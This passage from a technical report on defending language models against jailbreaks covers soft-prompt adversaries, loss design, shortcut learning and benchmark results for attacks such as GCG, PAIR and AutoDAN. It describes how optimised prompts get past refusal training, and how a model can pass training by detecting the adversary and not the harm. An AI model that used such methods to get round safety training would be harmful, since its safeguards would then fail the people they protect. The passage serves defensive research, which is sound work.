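The example with (−4, 0) treats the adversary as a constant that the developer adds to every request. A real soft prompt acts through attention, in which each position computes a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier positions. The weights add up to 1, so any weight that goes to the soft prompt comes out of the share for the request. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes the effect as an interpolation. If o is the result of attention at some position without the soft prompt, the new result is

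$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j$$

Here vⱼ is the vector that position j of the soft prompt contributes, and αⱼ is the weight it receives.

Suppose the attention results for the same two requests are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the soft prompt receives half the weight and contributes (−4, 0). The results move to (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Each is now at a squared distance of 0.25 from the target, less than any constant shift could achieve for both, because the soft prompt halves the difference between them. If it received all the weight and contributed (0, 0), both results would land on the target and would no longer depend on the request.

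The weights α also vary between requests, because each position's weights depend on its current content. The vectors vⱼ stay the same across requests if the soft prompt comes at the start of the input, because its positions cannot attend to the request that follows. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that such a soft prompt has the same effect as a particular set of fixed vectors inserted at every layer, provided the request keeps the same position numbers. One soft prompt can therefore move different requests by different amounts, but always using the same vectors.

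In a single attention step, the soft prompt shrinks all the attention weights within the request by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. This restriction loosens over many layers, because changing one layer's output changes the attention weights in the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that learned prefixes can alter attention patterns significantly in large language models. They attribute the poor performance of prefixes in these models to the trade-off between α and 1 − α rather than to this restriction.

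A soft prompt may also be unable to reach some targets. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested soft prompts on a network trained to predict tosses of coins with random biases. The prompts improved its predictions for new tasks, but could not adapt it optimally to a mixture of just two coins. So if a harmful request stays far from the benign target, the reason may be the limits of the soft prompt rather than the strength of the model's refusal training.

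### Prompts that erase the request

A soft prompt can minimize its loss and still fail as an adversary. As α in the interpolation formula approaches 1, the attention result depends less on the request. Wang and colleagues call this a loss of input specificity and expect it when a prefix is long compared with the input. The risk is greatest at the marker tokens that end a chat template, because they are the same for every request and get information about it only through attention. If they attend almost entirely to the soft prompt, their hidden representations will look benign whatever the user asked.

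Reading the model's answers is the most direct check. A specific harmful answer means the soft prompt has disguised the request, while a refusal means the soft prompt is too weak. A harmless answer that would suit almost any request suggests the soft prompt has erased the request's content.

A developer can make the check quantitative without generating anything harmful. Take n harmless requests and record the model's normal answer aᵢ to each request xᵢ. Then compare how likely that answer is after its own request and after another request x′ᵢ picked at random, with the soft prompt in place both times:

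$$S(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \Pr(a_i \mid [P;x_i]) - \log \Pr(a_i \mid [P;x'_i])\big]$$

Suppose an answer naming the Loire, the Rhône and the Seine has a log probability of −10 after "Name three rivers in France" and −45 after a request for a pancake recipe. The difference of 35 shows that the model still uses the question. If both values were −40, the soft prompt would have made the question irrelevant. Comparing S(P) with its value without a soft prompt shows how much of the question's effect on the answer remains.

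This test can miss a soft prompt that erases only harmful requests, since attention weights depend on the input. The developer can partly address this by training a probe, a classifier that identifies the subject of a harmful request, such as fraud or weapons, from hidden representations, and testing whether the subject can still be identified when the soft prompt is present. Training a new probe with the soft prompt present is a fairer test than reusing the old one, because the soft prompt may have moved the information to a different direction without removing it.

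The loss can also discourage erasure. It can include a penalty for making the model's normal answers to harmless requests less likely, or it can measure distance only along the refusal direction or a few directions related to refusal. In the example with two requests, if refusal depends only on the first coordinate, the constant shift of (−4, 0) already reaches a loss of 0 under this second approach and preserves the full difference between the requests. But measuring distance this way would miss any part of refusal that depends on other directions.

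### Layers, length and size

Very early layers make poor targets because the probes of He and colleagues could not reliably separate harmful requests from safe ones there, so the soft prompt has little distinction to remove. Very late layers are also poor targets because they are close to the choice of the next word, and a match there may require the model to begin its response to a harmful request with the same word as its response to a harmless one.

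Middle layers are a natural compromise. Chen and colleagues insert their vectors at layer 10 and measure the effect at layer 20 in all three of their models. But a soft prompt that reaches the target only in the middle layers can still fail, because later layers may recover the signs of harm from other positions. Including several layers in the loss makes this failure less likely. If hidden representations are larger in later layers, though, those layers can dominate the summed loss. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are 2 units apart at one layer and 20 at another. The squared distances are 4 and 400, so closing the gap at the second layer reduces the loss a hundred times as much. Dividing each layer's loss by its usual squared distance gives the layers similar weight.

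A longer soft prompt can express more, but beyond a certain length it stops improving performance. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that performance on ordinary language tasks rose with length up to 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for describing tables in words, then fell slightly. It also found that training vectors only at the input worked significantly worse than training them at every layer. A developer who needs a stronger adversary might therefore gain more from inserting vectors at every layer than from adding more at the input, although this makes the simulated attack even less like anything a user could type.

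The soft prompt's length relative to the request also matters. If every position received equal attention, a soft prompt of 20 vectors would get half the attention before a request of 20 tokens but only a tenth before one of 180. Training raises the soft prompt's share, but Wang and colleagues expect a prefix to have less influence as inputs get longer. A soft prompt trained on the one-sentence requests common in safety datasets could override short requests and barely affect long ones, so the training set should contain both.

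The vectors also need a size limit. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, soft prompts trained without one grew to more than 1,000 times the length of normal embeddings, and adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100%. Training a model against such an adversary may prepare it for internal states that no text can produce. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which they shrank the vectors back to the average length of a token embedding every few steps. This made training harder, and they were less confident that they had found the strongest attack. Even with this limit, a single vector still ended up relatively far from every token in the vocabulary, so limiting length does not make a vector resemble a word.

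Chen and colleagues found that making a shift too large can weaken the adversary. In Qwen2.5 7B, shifts produced more harmful answers as their size rose from 5 to 15, but larger shifts produced fewer. Models trained against these larger shifts were slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they used a size of only 1.5, so a limit that suits one model may be ten times too large for another.

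## Training the model against the soft prompt

Once a soft prompt moves harmful requests to the benign target, the developer trains the model to refuse them anyway. Every change to the model's weights alters the soft prompt's effect, so the two kinds of training have to alternate:

1. Draw a batch of harmful instructions x, each with a refusal y, and a batch of harmless ones, each with the answer a that the original model gave.
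2. Freeze the model's weights θ and update the soft prompt P once or several times to reduce the inner loss. Shrink any vector that exceeds the size limit.
3. Freeze P and compute the probability of each refusal, both with P in front of the harmful instruction and without it.
4. Compute the retain loss on the harmless instructions, again with and without P.
5. Update θ once to reduce the combined loss.
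6. Return to step 1 with new instructions.

The first round needs many more updates of P than later rounds, because P starts from random values. After the last round, the developer discards P and deploys the model.

### The outer loss

Step 5 reduces the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in H}\big[\log \Pr_\theta(y\mid[P;x]) + \log \Pr_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\in B}\big[\log \Pr_\theta(a\mid x) + \log \Pr_\theta(a\mid[P;x])\big]$$

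The first term is small when the model refuses harmful requests despite the soft prompt. A refusal with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6, and one with a probability of 90% contributes 0.1. The second term does the same for harmful requests without the soft prompt, so that the model keeps the refusals it already had. The last two terms, the retain loss, grow when the model's original answers to harmless requests become less likely, and λ sets their weight relative to the first two. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so a 200-token answer could easily outweigh a 10-token refusal unless the developer divides each term by the length of its answer.

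Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, also include a loss term that lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer ỹ. Their adversary makes small changes to the embeddings of each request, but the same term would work with a soft prompt, as + log Pr(ỹ | [P; x]). Because the term covers every token of the harmful answer, it also discourages the model from continuing a harmful answer that has already begun, which training on refusals alone does not do. Like an inner loss based on answers, it requires someone to supply the harmful answers.

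The term also has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss by another 23, although no user would notice, and the optimiser may damage other behaviour to achieve it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off beyond which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. They also tried a term based on log(1 − Pr(ỹ)), which stops rewarding the model once the harmful answer is unlikely. This term came from R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench to train models against text attacks from GCG. With this term, Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

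Their second algorithm, CAPO, sets a target for the difference between the two answers. Adapted to a soft prompt, it computes

$$h = \log\frac{\Pr_\theta(y\mid[P;x])}{\Pr_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\Pr_\theta(\tilde y\mid[P;x])}{\Pr_0(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where Pr₀ is the probability under the original model. The number h measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, which means that the odds of refusing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Overshooting the target costs as much as falling short, so the model has less reason to drift towards refusing everything, and CAPO needs no harmless training data. The original model must see the request without the attack, because training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues attacked its input as well.

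*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* suggests a simpler outer loss. The model's response to a plain harmful request serves as the teacher, and a student that sees a jailbroken version of the request learns to match that response. The training data contain 100 HarmBench requests, each with a jailbroken variant from PAIR. With a soft prompt P, the teacher would see x and the student would see [P; x], for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. However, the student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, including any answers the original model gives to harmful requests.

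### Detecting the prompt instead of the harm

The soft prompt appears with harmless requests in step 4, although nobody needs protection from those. Without them, the model could do well in training by learning to detect the soft prompt. The correct behaviour has four cases:

| | Without the soft prompt | With the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless request | Answer normally | Answer normally |

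If the developer trains only on harmful requests with the soft prompt and harmless requests without it, the rule "refuse if the soft prompt is present" fits every example, and the model can follow it without processing the request. Adding harmful requests without the soft prompt does not solve the problem, because the model can still refuse whenever the request is harmful or the soft prompt is present. Only harmless requests with the soft prompt contradict both rules.

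The shortcut would make the procedure useless, even though training would appear to go perfectly. Users of the deployed model never send the soft prompt, so a rule that depends on it never applies, and jailbreaks in ordinary text work as well as before. The shortcut is also easy to learn, because a universal soft prompt puts the same vectors in the same positions every time, and those vectors may be unlike any token's embedding.

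Xhonneux and colleagues found a real case of this failure in a model trained with R2D2, where the cue was phrasing. The harmful requests in its training data tend to be commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered both when they began with "Could you please", so it had evidently learned to refuse requests based on how they were phrased. Common utility tests missed this because they omit the chat template, and the model was much less likely to refuse without it. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands to expose the problem. Their own models refused far fewer of these than the R2D2 model did, though the researchers noticed some of the same sensitivity to phrasing.

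The missing case there was harmless commands, just as here it would be harmless requests with the soft prompt. *DACE* (2026) supplies the corresponding examples for text attacks. Its attacker rewrites harmless prompts to resemble jailbreaks while keeping them harmless, and the model learns to answer them.

Training on all four cases still leaves shortcuts. A soft prompt affects a request only through attention, so the model could learn not to attend to vectors that don't resemble token embeddings. It would then process [P; x] almost exactly like x, and behave correctly in all four cases without learning anything about disguised requests. The model could also recognise the soft prompt and subtract the shift it causes. More harmless examples would not help, because the model already behaves correctly. Instead, the developer has to make the soft prompt harder to recognise by keeping its vectors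 about as long as token embeddings, placing it at different positions and changing it often. Testing with ordinary text jailbreaks then shows whether the model has learned more than how to handle the soft prompt.

### Stale prompts and cycles

The soft prompt may become less effective during training, because the developer optimises it for particular weights and the outer step then changes them. After enough updates, it may barely change how the model processes harmful requests. The first term of the loss is then close to zero and the model learns little more, but the developer can't distinguish this from successful training by looking at the loss alone.

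A fixed adversary has this problem from the start. *AEGIS* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender together to stop malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, tried training the defender alone on a static set of attacks. The defender quickly overfitted to them and failed on new ones. Some early defences against universal perturbations of images computed a collection of perturbations in advance, while others trained a network to generate them. According to Mummadi and colleagues, these defences improved robustness only slightly, probably because the classifier overfitted to perturbations that stayed the same throughout training.

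Updating the adversary regularly can lead to cycling instead. Let one number θ stand for the model and another number p for the soft prompt, and let the model's loss be θp. The model takes a step to reduce the loss, and then the adversary takes one to increase it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - p, \qquad p \leftarrow p + \theta$$

Starting from θ = 1 and p = 0, the pair moves to (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0). The cycle repeats forever around (0, 0), where neither side could gain by moving. The equivalent in training would be a model that learns to resist one kind of soft prompt, then forgets it while learning to resist the next.

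The average of the six positions in the example is (0, 0), which suggests a remedy. In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each side responds to the average of its opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) trains image classifiers with an approximation of this process. A developer could do something similar by saving earlier soft prompts and sampling from them as well as the current one during training, so that the loss rises immediately if the model becomes vulnerable to an old attack again.

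Researchers disagree about how much the adversary needs to change between outer steps. Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation throughout training and update it only once after each update of the weights. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that such a perturbation stays effective as the weights change, so they compute new group perturbations for each batch. With their method, universal attacks needed perturbations about three times as large on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and about five times as large on street scenes, with at most a 5% loss of accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues report high robustness on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a persistent perturbation can stay effective in at least some cases, but a soft prompt acts through many layers of attention and may be harder to optimise.

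In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe another risk of a persistent adversary. They divide the weights of a small language model into simple parts, and train the division so that switching off parts an input does not need leaves the output unchanged. Their adversary searches for the combination of parts whose removal changes the output most. To save compute, they carry its choices over from batch to batch and update them three times per batch. They note that training could trap such an adversary in a local extremum, where no small step improves its choices even though better ones exist elsewhere, and that the adversarial loss would then be useless. They present this as a possibility, not something they observed, and guard against it by evaluating with a new adversary and more steps.

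Their results depended heavily on how many steps the adversary was trained for. They measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Against a fresh adversary, it was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.26 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a standard for interpretability. That argument doesn't apply to a defence against jailbreaks, so the developer should test it with a new soft prompt and train that prompt until more steps no longer strengthen the attack.

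Random restarts can also help an adversary escape a local extremum during training. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) attacks image classifiers by changing only a few pixels. Adding random restarts to the attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 33.9% to 18.1%, although the classifier was no weaker. A soft prompt that seems to have stopped working may likewise need a new starting point.

The developer can combine these remedies by keeping a small pool of soft prompts, drawing one for each batch, updating it several times, and occasionally replacing the oldest with a new one trained from random values. A pool also makes it harder for the model to recognise a single set of vectors. But the prompts may all converge on the same solution, so it is worth checking whether they shift the model's hidden representations in different directions.

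One way to measure whether the adversary is still working is to compare the classifier's accuracy just before and just after each update of the perturbation, as Shafahi and colleagues did. Updates that used only the sign of the gradient produced a larger gap in accuracy than plain gradient steps, and more robust classifiers. Plain steps were also weak at attacking an undefended network, which still had 42.56% accuracy after 160 steps, compared with about 13% under the other three optimisers they tried. In soft prompt training, the developer can track how much step 2 lowers the inner loss. If the change is close to zero while the requests remain far from the benign target, the soft prompt is probably stuck.

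### The cost of each round

A shared soft prompt needs fewer updates per round than perturbations fitted to each request, because later rounds build on earlier ones. A forward pass through the model takes roughly one unit of compute per request. Computing gradients for the soft prompt takes about one more unit, and computing gradients for the weights as well takes about another.

Suppose a batch has n harmful and n harmless requests. The outer step covers all four cases, so it processes 4n inputs at three units of compute each, or 12n units. Fitting a separate perturbation to each harmful request with eight inner steps adds 8 × 2n = 16n, for a total of 28n. Updating one shared soft prompt once adds only 2n, for a total of 14n, so sharing halves the compute per round. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests without an adversary would take 6n, so the shared version uses about 2.3 times as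 much compute. This is close to the factor of two that Shafahi and colleagues reported for images. These totals exclude the initial training of the soft prompt and the compute for the extra length it adds to each input.

The inner steps take a similar share of the compute in related methods. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight inner steps account for about two-thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training. To reduce this, they find the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model. The copy omits a quarter of the neurons in the small networks that follow each attention step, those that matter least to the attack. This cut the compute per round by about 20%, but in a test with the 1.4-billion-weight model Pythia, it raised the success rate of the GCG attack from 26% to 33%. Removing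 half the neurons raised it to 89%, because perturbations found on that copy no longer worked on the full model.

The full method, LAT-ReFT, also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to one hidden layer. On average, it used 29.6% less compute per round than latent adversarial training, and the number of values it trained was about 0.01% of the number of weights in the model. But it was less robust on Llama 3.1 8B, where GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after latent adversarial training. All these experiments used classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and classifying film reviews, so they do not show whether the method can teach refusal.

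GCG succeeded against the Pythia classifier 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last position of the input, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20. He, Lin and colleagues prove that correcting the last position is not enough in general, because later attention steps bring in information from uncorrected positions. This finding may also apply to soft prompts. A soft prompt acts on every position after it, so a developer who wants to train only part of the model should probably not confine the changes to the end of the request.

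Generating universal perturbations can still take a lot of computation if the developer needs many of them. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't use them. The method is based on the observation that a universal perturbation lowers the entropy of an image classifier's hidden layers, meaning that a few neurons dominate the rest. The training adversary alters each image to lower this entropy, without aiming for any wrong label, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. Across seven networks, the average success rate of universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell by about two percentage points. Like the soft prompt, the adversary reproduces a sign of attack in the hidden layers instead of a wrong output. The result supports the general idea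 of training against such a sign, although the method was applied to images and altered each one separately.

### Results from continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), developed by Xhonneux and colleagues, is the natural baseline for a soft prompt because it also attacks through vectors that need not match any token. It adds a vector to the embedding of every token in the request and limits the length of each added vector to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. It optimizes these vectors over ten gradient steps to make a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer step then trains the model to answer "Sorry, I can't do that", and also trains it on a separate set of ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

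Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether resistance to these small changes would carry over to attacks in text. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, using 40 HarmBench requests. CAT improved average robustness in every model. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr 7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the same model trained with R2D2. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the other models trained with CAT, but no attack succeeded against a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with CAPO. With only 40 requests, an attack with a true success rate of a few per cent could easily have no successes.

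When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training of Gemma 2B without the attacks, robustness did not improve, so the gains did not come from additional practice at refusing. A single large inner step worked about as well as ten, with a slightly worse balance between robustness and usefulness, which is encouraging for a loop that updates the soft prompt only once per round. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this rests on only about four data points.

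CAT took much less compute than training on text attacks. R2D2 uses 2,570 passes through the model to compute one attack, about 128 times as many as the 20 CAT uses. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduced compute by a factor of at least 299 over a full training run. Part of that larger reduction comes from shorter training with smaller batches, so the number of passes per attack is the better comparison.

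CAT never perturbs harmless requests, so its training lacks the examples that guard against the detection shortcut. It still improved resistance to text attacks, so training can work without those examples. The shortcut may be harder to learn in CAT because its perturbations are small and differ between requests. A universal soft prompt is a much more obvious cue, so leaving out perturbed harmless requests would be riskier.

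Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated CAT on six models and also measured the quality of the answers. A judge model compared each answer to a harmless request with one from an older OpenAI model, and a win rate of 50% means equal quality:

| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
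|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Every model became more robust but gave worse answers, and Mistral's answers became far worse. Any soft prompt method should therefore have to match this robustness at the same level of usefulness.

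### Why changes to embeddings could protect against text

Fu and Wang explain mathematically why training with altered embeddings should help against attacks made of ordinary tokens, but for a much simpler system than a language model. Their model is a single layer of attention without the usual softmax function, and its task is linear regression. The input contains N worked examples, each pairing a list of numbers with a value, and the model must predict the value for a new list. A matrix W converts each list into an embedding.

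During training, the adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to a distance ε. During testing, it can no longer touch the embeddings and instead moves the last M lists themselves by up to ρ, much as a jailbreak adds text to the end of a request. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this test attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

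The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which describe how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator, so training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers the limit on the error from attacks on the input. If σ_min is 1 and the other quantities stay fixed, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17 and divides the first part by 8.5.

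This upper limit on the error explains how protection could pass from one kind of attack to the other, but the actual error may not fall as fast, and the constant remains however large ε becomes. The proof also replaces the training loss with a larger one that is easier to solve. It doesn't justify making ε as large as possible in a real model, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger perturbations made Gemma more robust but less useful.

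Because very large singular values increase the formula's numerator and very small ones reduce its denominator, Fu and Wang added a penalty to training on the variance of the embedding table's singular values, and called the result ER-CAT. In Vicuna, it raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, while the success rate of GCG rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. In Llama 2, it lowered the success rate of GCG from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in the win rate. But in Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and the success rate of another text attack, BEAST, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. Varying the strength of the penalty had little consistent effect, so the experiments only partly support the theory behind it.

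The theorem does not apply directly to a universal soft prompt. The theorem's adversary chooses separate changes for every example in every task, while a soft prompt adds the same vectors to all requests and leaves the requests' embeddings unchanged. Like Mądry and colleagues' guarantee, the theorem assumes an adversary that directly maximises the training error. A comparable result for soft prompts would have to show that the shared vectors cause the same internal changes as text attacks, and that the model cannot remove those changes just by recognising the vectors.

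## Defences that train their own adversarial prompts

Searches for this report found no study that uses a loss on hidden representations to train a model's weights against a universal soft prompt. The closest recent work, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), trains a model against simulated jailbreak activations, but produces them with learned directions in the hidden layers instead of a soft prompt.

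Three other defences train adversarial prompts, and together they contain most of the method's parts. *Adversarial Tuning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) learns text suffixes that work on many requests, refines them for individual requests, and trains models to refuse the resulting prompts. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) alternates between improving an attack text and improving a protective one. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversarial soft prompt and uses it while the model generates answers, a technique called Adversarial Contrastive Decoding.

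| Method | Adversarial prompt | Shared across requests? | Loss that trains it | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal soft prompt training | Soft | Yes | On representations | Yes |
| Adversarial Tuning | Text | At first, then fitted to each request | On answers | Yes |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Text | Yes | On answers | No |
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | Soft | Yes | On answers | No |

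All three defences train their prompts on the model's answers, so none can show whether moving hidden representations to a benign target would work as well. Yu and colleagues define their adversary by hidden representations, but apply it directly to the layers.

### Starting individual attacks from a shared prompt

Text attacks are slow to generate. According to Liu and colleagues, GCG can take 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to attack one request to a Llama model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, attacking all 468 requests in their training set would take 156 hours.

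To save time, they first sorted the requests into groups with similar content and learned one suffix for each group. For group j, with a set of requests Dⱼ, the suffix uⱼ minimises

$$-\sum_{x \in D_j} \log \Pr(\tilde y \mid [x; u_j])$$

where ỹ is the harmful answer that the attacker wants for request x. They learned each suffix on the requests farthest from the centre of the group, presumably so that it would also work on unusual ones. Each request then received a copy of its group's suffix, and further GCG steps adapted the copy to that request.

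Grouping similar requests makes a shared adversary stronger. Suppose four requests are at (4, 1), (4, 1.2), (4, −1) and (4, −1.2), and the benign target is (0, 0). The best single shift for all four leaves them at an average squared distance of 1.22 from the target. With the best shift for the upper pair and another for the lower pair, the average falls to 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to start from a shared suffix. Suppose each step lowers the loss by the same amount on average. If the loss is L₀ at an ordinary starting point, L_u with the shared suffix and L_min at the end, then the shared suffix reduces the number of steps by a factor of

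$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\min}}{L_u - L_{\min}}$$

With losses of 2.5, 0.7 and 0.5, that would be a factor of 10. But progress usually slows near a minimum, so the measured step counts are better evidence. GCG needed 313 steps on average from its usual starting point, 92 with an ordinary universal suffix and 20 with the suffixes of Liu and colleagues. Learning the shared suffixes also takes compute, but the developer can spread that compute over all the requests.

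The same approach could make a universal soft prompt a stronger adversary. Using one extra step to fit a copy of the prompt to each harmful request would raise the compute per round from 14n to 16n units in the earlier estimate for n harmful and n harmless requests, compared with 28n for eight individual steps. The vectors would also differ slightly between requests, making it harder for the model to recognise a fixed prompt.

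### What the model learns from the suffixes

GPT-4 wrote a refusal for each attack, with a short explanation of the harm. Liu and colleagues trained the model on the attacks and refusals using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a second stage, a team of language models rewrote harmful requests in ordinary language until they worked against the partly trained model. Liu and colleagues then trained the model again on the most successful rewrites.

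The paper describes this as an inner and an outer optimisation, but the model receives the attacks in only two batches. Within each stage, the adversary stays fixed while the model's weights change. Soft prompt training instead uses an alternating loop in which the adversary keeps adapting.

The tests used 52 requests that Liu and colleagues had held out from AdvBench and 100 from another collection, MaliciousInstruct. Five attacks targeted Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model with weaker safety training. On AdvBench, the attacks' average success rate fell from 51.15% to 0% for Vicuna and from 9.62% to 0% for Llama. On MaliciousInstruct, it fell from 52.2% to 0.2% for Vicuna and from 8.2% to 0% for Llama.

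These rates come from language-model judges. Liu and colleagues also counted answers with no stock refusal phrase, but that measure favours their own models. They had instructed GPT-4 to begin its refusals with phrases such as "As a responsible AI", which is also on the measure's list of refusal phrases.

Since the full procedure includes rewrites by language models, the results after the first stage say more about training on optimised prompts. The table gives success rates against Vicuna, again according to the judges:

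| Training | AutoDAN, AdvBench | PAIR, AdvBench | AutoDAN, MaliciousInstruct | PAIR, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.31% | 34.62% | 94% | 37% |
| First stage, suffixes selected by refusal phrases | 71.15% | 30.77% | 64% | 19% |
| First stage, suffixes selected by judges | 3.85% | 11.54% | 3% | 10% |
| Both stages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Training on suffixes alone protected the model well against attacks not used in training. After the first stage, PAIR succeeded on 6 of the 52 AdvBench requests, down from 18. The second stage reduced this to 0, but its training examples, like PAIR's attacks, were rewrites by a language model, so the test attacks were more similar to the training examples than in the first stage.

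The two rows for the first stage differ in how Liu and colleagues decided whether to keep a change to a suffix. In one version, they kept it if the model produced refusal phrases less often on a validation set, and in the other, if the judges found more harmful answers. The first rule can favour a suffix that makes the model produce nonsense, because nonsense contains no refusal. Models trained on suffixes chosen by that rule remained very vulnerable to AutoDAN.

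This comparison is useful for designing a soft prompt because a representation loss can also fall without the model giving harmful answers. It suggests that checking the answers during the inner step could matter a great deal. The same kind of judge selected the suffixes and scored the final attacks, which may have biased the comparison, but the refusal-phrase measure shows a similar contrast. On that measure, AutoDAN succeeded on 86.54% of AdvBench requests under one rule and 3.85% under the other.

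Training on the attack prompts also protected models that weren't used to create them. Liu and colleagues trained seven other models on prompts made for Llama 2 7B, then attacked them with AutoDAN. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 90.38% to 0% for Qwen1.5 7B and from 26.92% to 1.92% for Mistral 7B, but only from 17.31% to 9.62% for Llama 2 13B. The adversary never adapted to these models, so regular updates may matter less for varied text attacks than for a single repeated soft prompt. Developers usually can't reuse a soft prompt with other models, because its vectors belong to one model's embedding space.

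### Limits of training on text attacks

The defence was much weaker against jailbreaks written by people. Liu and colleagues combined prompts from sources such as Reddit and Discord with AdvBench requests to make 1,820 tests. For Vicuna, the judges counted these successes:

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.14% |
| Adversarial Tuning | 7.31% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 2.31% |
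| Fine-tuning on safety data | 1.37% |
| Adversarial Tuning with added safety text in the input | 0.71% |

Training on ordinary safety data protected Vicuna better here than training on the optimised attacks did, although the same data had barely helped against the five automated attacks, which still succeeded 40.77% of the time on average on AdvBench. Optimising an adversary makes it strong in the region it searches, but that region may not contain the long role-play prompts that people write. A universal soft prompt could have the same weakness, because the inner loss does not directly reward prompts that affect the model as those jailbreaks do. The success rate against Llama was only 0.11% without any defence, so the test provides little evidence about defending that model. Adding the safety text to the tuned Llama's input raised the rate from 0% to 1.37%.

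Adversarial Tuning also reduced the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding from 34.70 to 32.33 for Vicuna and from 17.36 to 13.83 for Llama. Mixing in ordinary instruction data raised the averages to 40.68 and 35.82, above those of the original models. Most of this large gain must come from the added data. In Vicuna, the coding score rose from 1.98 to 37.17, while the score on school mathematics fell from 33.5 to 22.5. The main robustness results are for models trained without the extra data, so they do not apply to the models with the improved scores. None of the five tests measures over-refusal.

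Liu and colleagues suggest that the training works by changing the model's internal representations. They plotted the hidden representations of malicious instructions before and after training, and the two sets were clearly separate. But almost any fine-tuning moves representations, and the plot does not compare malicious instructions with harmless ones, so it doesn't show that training made the model better at separating them.

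### Alternating between an attack and a protective prefix

Prompt Adversarial Tuning alternates in the way that the full method requires, but it trains a protective text instead of the model. Mo and colleagues put a prefix g of 15 tokens before each user's request and, during training, an attack text s of 20 tokens after each harmful one. Every round makes one update to the attack and then one to the prefix. For a harmful request x, the attack minimises

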